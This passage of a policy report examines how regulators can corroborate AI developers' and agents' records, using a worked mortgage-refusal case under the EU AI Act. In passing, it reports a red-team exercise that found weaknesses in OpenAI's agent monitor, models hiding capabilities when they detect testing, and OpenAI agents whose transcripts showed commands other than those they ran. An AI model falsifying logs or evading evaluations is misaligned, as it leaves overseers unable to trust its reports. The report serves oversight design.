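The rule on interviews is more restrictive. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the system's logs. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's attestation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, but it also means that an employee's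 account that might contradict the company's records may need the company's approval before Apollo can publish it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't provide employee-level access but welcomes it because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

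Assessors can also produce their own evidence. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, according to its list of updates. Like the staged attacks that DORA requires of some banks, these exercises can reveal what the monitoring missed.

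### Why developers limit what they share

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Publishing evidence of how a company sped up its research could help competitors do the same, which might be dangerous. However, the same argument would justify withholding almost any evidence about how a frontier developer works, and outsiders can't judge whether a redaction was necessary without seeing what it removed.

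Sharing information with evaluators also gives attackers more places to steal it from. METR had two security incidents in the first eight months of 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could still reasonably ask evaluators to work on the developer's computers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

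User privacy is another reason. The best evidence of how a model behaves with the public may be millions of private conversations, including medical and legal ones. The Hugging Face investigation largely avoided this problem because the transcripts came from tests. With records of ordinary use, a developer could remove names or let evaluators run searches without taking copies, but the evaluators would then have to check that these precautions hadn't removed the evidence they needed.

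The evaluators accept some confidentiality, but they mainly demand the right to disclose what they couldn't see or publish, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

These reasons are stronger arguments against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a regulator. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. METR's table of redacted evidence would give the Commission a good idea of what to request from Anthropic under Article 91. But the Commission would first have to establish that it needed evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research to assess the company's compliance with the Act, and Anthropic might dispute that.

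## Which of the older demands carry over to AI, and where do they fail?

Regulators mostly use four remedies for records they distrust: records from outsiders, shared control of data, logs that expose changes, and a right to inspect. Each has a rough equivalent for AI, but existing law covers some much better than others.

| Older demand | Closest AI equivalent | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
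| Outside records of key facts | A record of the agent's action from the service it used or the company that runs the model | Permits it but has no general requirement | Requires outside records of a borrower's income, but not of what an agent did |
| Trial data that the sponsor doesn't solely control | Test results that an outside evaluator receives as the test runs | Permits it, and lets the European Commission run its own tests of general-purpose models | Permits it but has no general requirement |
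| An audit trail that exposes changes | A log with checkpoints held outside the firm | Will require logs for high-risk systems, but not outside checkpoints | Requires audit trails in some industries, but has no general rule for AI |
| Inspection that the firm can't refuse | Access to documents, data, logs and sometimes the model | Requires it for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Lets examiners inspect lenders, but gives no general right to inspect frontier developers |

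European law is strongest on inspection, but it rarely requires anyone other than the firm to write the records or hold a copy. An inspector with full powers may therefore find only records that the firm wrote and kept itself.

Shared control of test data would be fairly easy to copy from medicine. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 prompts to test whether its model will help write malicious software, and the testing program immediately sends each answer to an outside evaluator. If the developer later deletes 40 embarrassing answers, the evaluator still has them. But the developer could first run the test five times in private, fix the model's answers to those prompts, and connect the evaluator only for the sixth run. Drug companies have to register most trials in a public database, which makes it harder to hide a trial with bad results. Developers could register evaluations too, but neither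 the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires this.

### A mortgage refusal in 2028

Suppose Lena Vos applies to a Dutch bank for a mortgage in March 2028, when the AI Act's record-keeping duties should apply to new credit-assessment systems. The bank uses an outside vendor's AI agent, which runs on a model the vendor rents from an AI developer. Under the Act, the vendor is the agent's provider and the bank is its deployer.

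Vos earns €3,800 a month and the mortgage would cost €1,150, or 30 percent of her income, which is below the bank's limit of 32 percent. The agent's log lists her income as €3,400, which raises the ratio to 34 percent, and the agent recommends refusal. A loan officer approves the refusal, and the bank's letter gives housing costs as the reason.

| Record | Writer | What it shows | How the regulator could get it |
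|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip and tax assessment | The hospital and the tax authority | Income of €3,800 a month | From the bank's file or from Vos |
| Agent log | The vendor's software | Three calls to the model, an income of €3,400 and a recommendation to refuse | From the vendor or the bank, depending on who controls it |
| Model call record | The AI developer | Four calls, one of them about Vos's neighbourhood | Possibly through the EU's AI Office |
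| Gateway log | The bank's mail system | The refusal letter went out at 14:06 | From the bank |
| Human approval | The bank's sign-in system | An officer's account opened the case at 14:02:19 and approved the refusal nine seconds later | From the bank |

The bank's ordinary financial supervisor would normally enforce the AI Act here, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. This helps because the same supervisor can use DORA's powers over the bank's technology. But if the vendor hosts the agent, the supervisor may have to get the agent's log from the vendor.

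The model call record is the hardest to obtain because the AI developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the credit agent. Article 75(3) of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets an authority ask the AI Office to enforce access if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. But it is unclear whether a record of one customer's calls counts as information "related to the general-purpose AI model". The developer may also have kept no copy, perhaps because the bank wanted its customers' data deleted quickly.

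With all five records, the supervisor could tell that the agent used the wrong income, because the agent's log doesn't match the payslip and the tax assessment. The call record would help locate the mistake. If the developer received a payslip with €3,800 on it and the model replied with €3,400, the model misread the payslip. If the figure was already wrong when it reached the developer, the fault was probably in the vendor's software.

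The approval record shows that somebody used the officer's account to approve the refusal before the letter went out. Nine seconds is hardly long enough to read a mortgage application, but the officer might have studied the documents elsewhere. The supervisor can't tell from these records whether the officer really reviewed the case. If the supervisor distrusts the bank, even the approval is uncertain, because the bank controls the sign-in system.

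The supervisor also can't determine why the agent refused Vos. The developer's record contains a call, missing from the agent's log, that described her neighbourhood to the model as having a high turnover of residents. This may not have affected the decision, since 34 percent was over the limit anyway. Or the neighbourhood may have counted against her, with the ratio serving only as a justification. The supervisor, who would know about the call only from the developer's record, could have the vendor rerun the case without the neighbourhood description, which would provide evidence but not certainty.

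An entry can also be present but useless. If the agent's log shows a query to a credit register but leaves out the question and the answer, nobody can tell from the log what the agent learned. *Auditable Agents* classes such an action as covered but not recoverable. The credit register might have its own record of the query. If the vendor's system consists of several agents, the supervisor would also need the messages between them. Guda and colleagues found that none of the agent frameworks in their lending deployment recorded each decision well enough to explain a refusal.

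### The applicant as a witness

Vos may be a better check on the bank than any log, because she knows what she earns. If the bank rejects her, the EU's Mortgage Credit Directive requires it to tell her promptly and, where applicable, to say that it based the decision on automated processing. The directive's *Chapter 6 Creditworthiness Assessment* also requires lenders to verify an applicant's information, using "independently verifiable documentation when necessary". This is looser than the American demand for third-party records. The European and American verification rules both mainly guard against lending too easily, but a payslip that verifies an applicant's income can also protect them from a wrongful refusal.

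EU data-protection law could give Vos the figures she needs. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises its judgment in a case where a mobile phone company refused an Austrian a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that such people are entitled to learn which of their personal data were used in the decision and how. It suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, and ruled that handing over the algorithm alone isn't enough.

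If the bank wrote that it had used an income of €3,400 and needed about €3,600, Vos could show the mistake with her payslip, without access to the vendor's log. The bank might reply that the right to an explanation of automated decisions doesn't apply because the officer made the decision, and offer the nine-second approval as proof. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation could still help her.

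Vos can't check the neighbourhood query because she doesn't know it happened. An applicant can reliably confirm her own income, but little else that the agent considered.

### Where the comparison with a payslip fails

A mortgage lender must disregard an applicant's unsupported claim about income, but it can check a payslip, which the employer writes. Usually no outsider records a training run or how a developer's staff use an unreleased model, so a regulator that disregarded the developer's own account would have almost nothing left to examine.

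The regulator would therefore have to arrange a second record before the training run starts. The AI Act gives it little basis for doing so, because the Act generally exempts development work before a product goes on the market.

The payslip also gives the lender most of what it needs, because affordability is largely arithmetic once the income is known. But a regulator with a perfect log of an AI system still has to work out why the system acted as it did and whether it is safe. If an agent has handled 3,000 cases without a serious failure, a regulator can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, assuming future cases resemble past ones and nobody changes the model. Even then, a bank that uses the agent for 100,000 applications could have nearly 100 serious failures.

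Another weakness of test records is that a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, gives priority to evaluations that still work when this happens (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A payslip is the same whoever asks for it, but an evaluator could keep a perfect, independent copy of a test in which the model hid what it could do.

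The older rules also assume that people do the tampering. An AI agent may be able to alter records too, as OpenAI's agents did when they made their transcripts show different commands from the ones they ran. Moving a log from the vendor to an outside custodian helps little if the agent can log in to the custodian's server with a stolen password. Neither the operator nor the agent must be able to alter the log. One simple precaution is to let the agent's computer send entries to the custodian but not change or delete them.

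The auditor may also use AI that shares the agent's faults, as Ghanem and Al-Bander warn. If the model misread Vos's payslip, another copy might misread it the same way and confirm the error. An ordinary program that compares two numbers would be a better auditor for a sum like hers.

### Objections to keeping more records

Every extra copy of a record about Vos gives someone another chance to steal her financial data. EU data-protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, so a regulator can't simply require the vendor, the developer and the bank to store everything. Zhao proposes that a second writer keep only the fields needed to decide a particular claim, with limits on access and storage. For example, a second record used to check Vos's income would need the figure the agent used, but not her whole payslip.

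This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The neighbourhood query mattered, but nobody had expected to need it, so a narrowly designed record would have left it out. Staff have privacy interests too. The times that cast doubt on the officer's review also let the bank monitor how fast each officer works. As a compromise, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests giving people different views of the same record. Vos might see the action that affected her and how to challenge it, while an auditor sees the permissions and policy versions behind it.

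Regulators also face limits on what they can store. Under *Article 78* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they may request only "strictly necessary" data and must delete it once they no longer need it. A regulator would therefore make a poor permanent archive for mortgage files. It could more easily hold checkpoints, which reveal changes to a log without containing customers' details.

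Companies also object that inspection would expose trade secrets. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. The AI Act also lets authorities see more than the public. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how developers of general-purpose models give authorities sensitive information in confidence but publish only a summary of their training content.

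This arrangement protects genuine secrets fairly well. The vendor can delay an inspection by marking everything confidential, but can't defeat it that way. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may hinder the Act's transparency rules by claiming secrecy for basic features of a system.

Cost is a stronger objection for small firms. The savings bank with 60 staff can't employ people to study an agent's logs. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation acknowledges that small and medium-sized firms struggle with administrative burdens and calls for proportionate rules. But Vos loses the same house whether a large bank or a small one refuses her, so exempting small firms completely would be hard to justify.

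The vendor can bear much of the cost instead, by building logging and checkpoints into the agent once and spreading the expense across all its customers. The savings bank would still need to check its own settings and investigate complaints. Banks could also share an auditor, as some do when they audit cloud companies. None of this helps much when a small firm has built an agent for itself.

A fourth worry is that a few large companies would end up holding everyone's records. A break-in at one custodian could then expose the customers of thousands of banks. Some cloud companies also develop AI models, so the same company could run the model, host the agent and hold the supposedly independent log. The fix is to leave the full records where they are and send out only the checkpoints. If 5,000 banks each sent a regulator one 32-byte checkpoint a day, they would add up to about 58 megabytes a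 year. The regulator could store the checkpoints itself and send copies to several unrelated custodians.

The hardest objection to answer is that a sealed log can create false confidence. A vendor can truthfully advertise a sealed log with an outside checkpoint even if the log omits the neighbourhood query, and buyers may stop asking questions once they see the seal. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, independent checks in four, a way to recover from mistakes in two, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in one.

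The documents were chosen for their technical detail, and companies may have safeguards they don't describe in public, so we can't tell from the numbers how often real agents lack these features. Judging by the numbers, though, engineers seem to write much more about recording actions than about correcting them. Zhao suggests that anyone offered "tamper-proof logs" should ask which record the agent doesn't write. To answer that question about Vos's refusal, the vendor would have to name the developer's call record and admit if it had no copy.

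### How far the law lets inspectors go

In the United States, constitutional limits on searches apply to business records. The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), about an ordinance that required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to the police on demand. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck down the inspection provision, five votes to four, because owners could not get a neutral review of the demand before they faced a penalty. It did not question the duty to keep the register.

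A law requiring AI companies to keep logs would therefore probably survive this kind of challenge, but a law that fined them immediately for refusing to hand the logs to an inspector might not. Legislators could avoid the problem by letting a company contest a demand before any penalty applied.

The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries and has applied it to businesses such as mines and gun dealers. It declined to include hotels, as Proskauer's *Supreme Court Invalidates Los Angeles Law Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* (2015) explains. According to Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, the decision seems to narrow the exception. AI development has only a short history of regulation, so a government lawyer would be unwise to count on the exception.

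A chance to object also gives a dishonest company time to edit its records. In the hotel case, the Court suggested that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until a hearing. An officer can't guard a log on a thousand servers, but a checkpoint taken before the dispute would at least expose a change.

Laws that make companies publish information raise separate questions about free speech and property. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge accepted that details of training data could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

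That ruling decided only that xAI was not entitled to emergency relief, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses, and xAI appealed. A July brief in the appeal, *X.AI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the summaries are commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than political speech. xAI has also challenged Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

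A confidential demand from a regulator should be easier to defend than a duty to publish, because the company's competitors wouldn't see the answer. The xAI litigation doesn't settle whether it is. A legislature that wants usable evidence more than public disclosure can reduce the legal risk by asking for records in confidence and specifying what each one is for.

In the EU, the main limits are in the AI Act itself, such as its restrictions on demanding source code. These limits are a minor obstacle in Vos's case, because the developer's call record would be much more useful than the vendor's code.

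### Proposals for checking less

Nobody can corroborate everything an agent does, and the objections about privacy and cost are strongest when someone tries to. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the work, but none is yet a general legal requirement for AI.

Zhao proposes adding a second writer for each class of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. Suppose the bank's agent makes 200 tool calls for each mortgage application, and the bank handles 1,000 applications a month. If only the credit check, the decision and the letter needed corroboration, the bank would compare 3,000 actions a month instead of 200,000. Shi and DiFranzo similarly want human attention to come before changes that are hard to reverse or affect someone other than the user. A refusal letter is hard to reverse because the seller may accept another offer before Vos can appeal.

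This approach is weak because someone has to decide beforehand which actions are consequential. The bank would probably have treated the neighbourhood query as routine research. A regulator could reduce this problem by writing the list of consequential actions itself and including any request for information about an applicant, though this would leave more records to compare.

Zhao also proposes that a person approve a defined batch of actions at once, because someone who has to approve every action may start clicking without reading. Batch approval makes sense for sending 30 documents to one lawyer, but it works badly for mortgage refusals, because applicants' circumstances differ and an officer who approved 30 refusals together would be even less likely to notice Vos's income.

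Random sampling would suit them better. Suppose the supervisor picks 100 refusals each year and compares the agent's figures with the applicants' documents. If 2 percent of all refusals used the wrong income, the sample would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one refusal in 1,000 was wrong, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. Sampling is good for finding recurring faults, but the supervisor would have to rely on complaints from people like Vos to find most of the rare ones.

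The supervisor should choose the cases only after the vendor has sent its checkpoints, so that the vendor can't alter the chosen files. It should also draw the cases from a list that the vendor doesn't write, such as the bank's record of refusal letters, because a sample drawn from the vendor's own list could never include a case that the agent failed to log. If the supervisor also distrusts the bank, it could use a credit register's list of applicants whom the bank looked up.

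Ghanem and Al-Bander propose setting the standard by risk. They would require signatures and outside witnesses only for the records that an auditor's conclusion depends on, and let a third party recheck a sample of them. For high-risk uses, their provisional minimum would also require an auditor from a separate organisation, using a different model family from the agent's. For safety-critical systems, a third party would appoint and pay the auditor, and the evidence would have to come from attested hardware or a mathematical proof. Low-risk systems could rely on an internal audit team and ordinary logs.

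The high-risk minimum would require Vos's bank to hire an outside auditor and seal the agent's income figures and decisions. Most of the 200 calls could stay in an ordinary log. That seems affordable for a large bank, and a vendor could arrange it for small ones. But the bank or the vendor would still choose and pay the auditor, as the mortgage servicers did in the foreclosure reviews. For a sample of 100 refusals a year, the supervisor could instead appoint the auditor and bill the bank.
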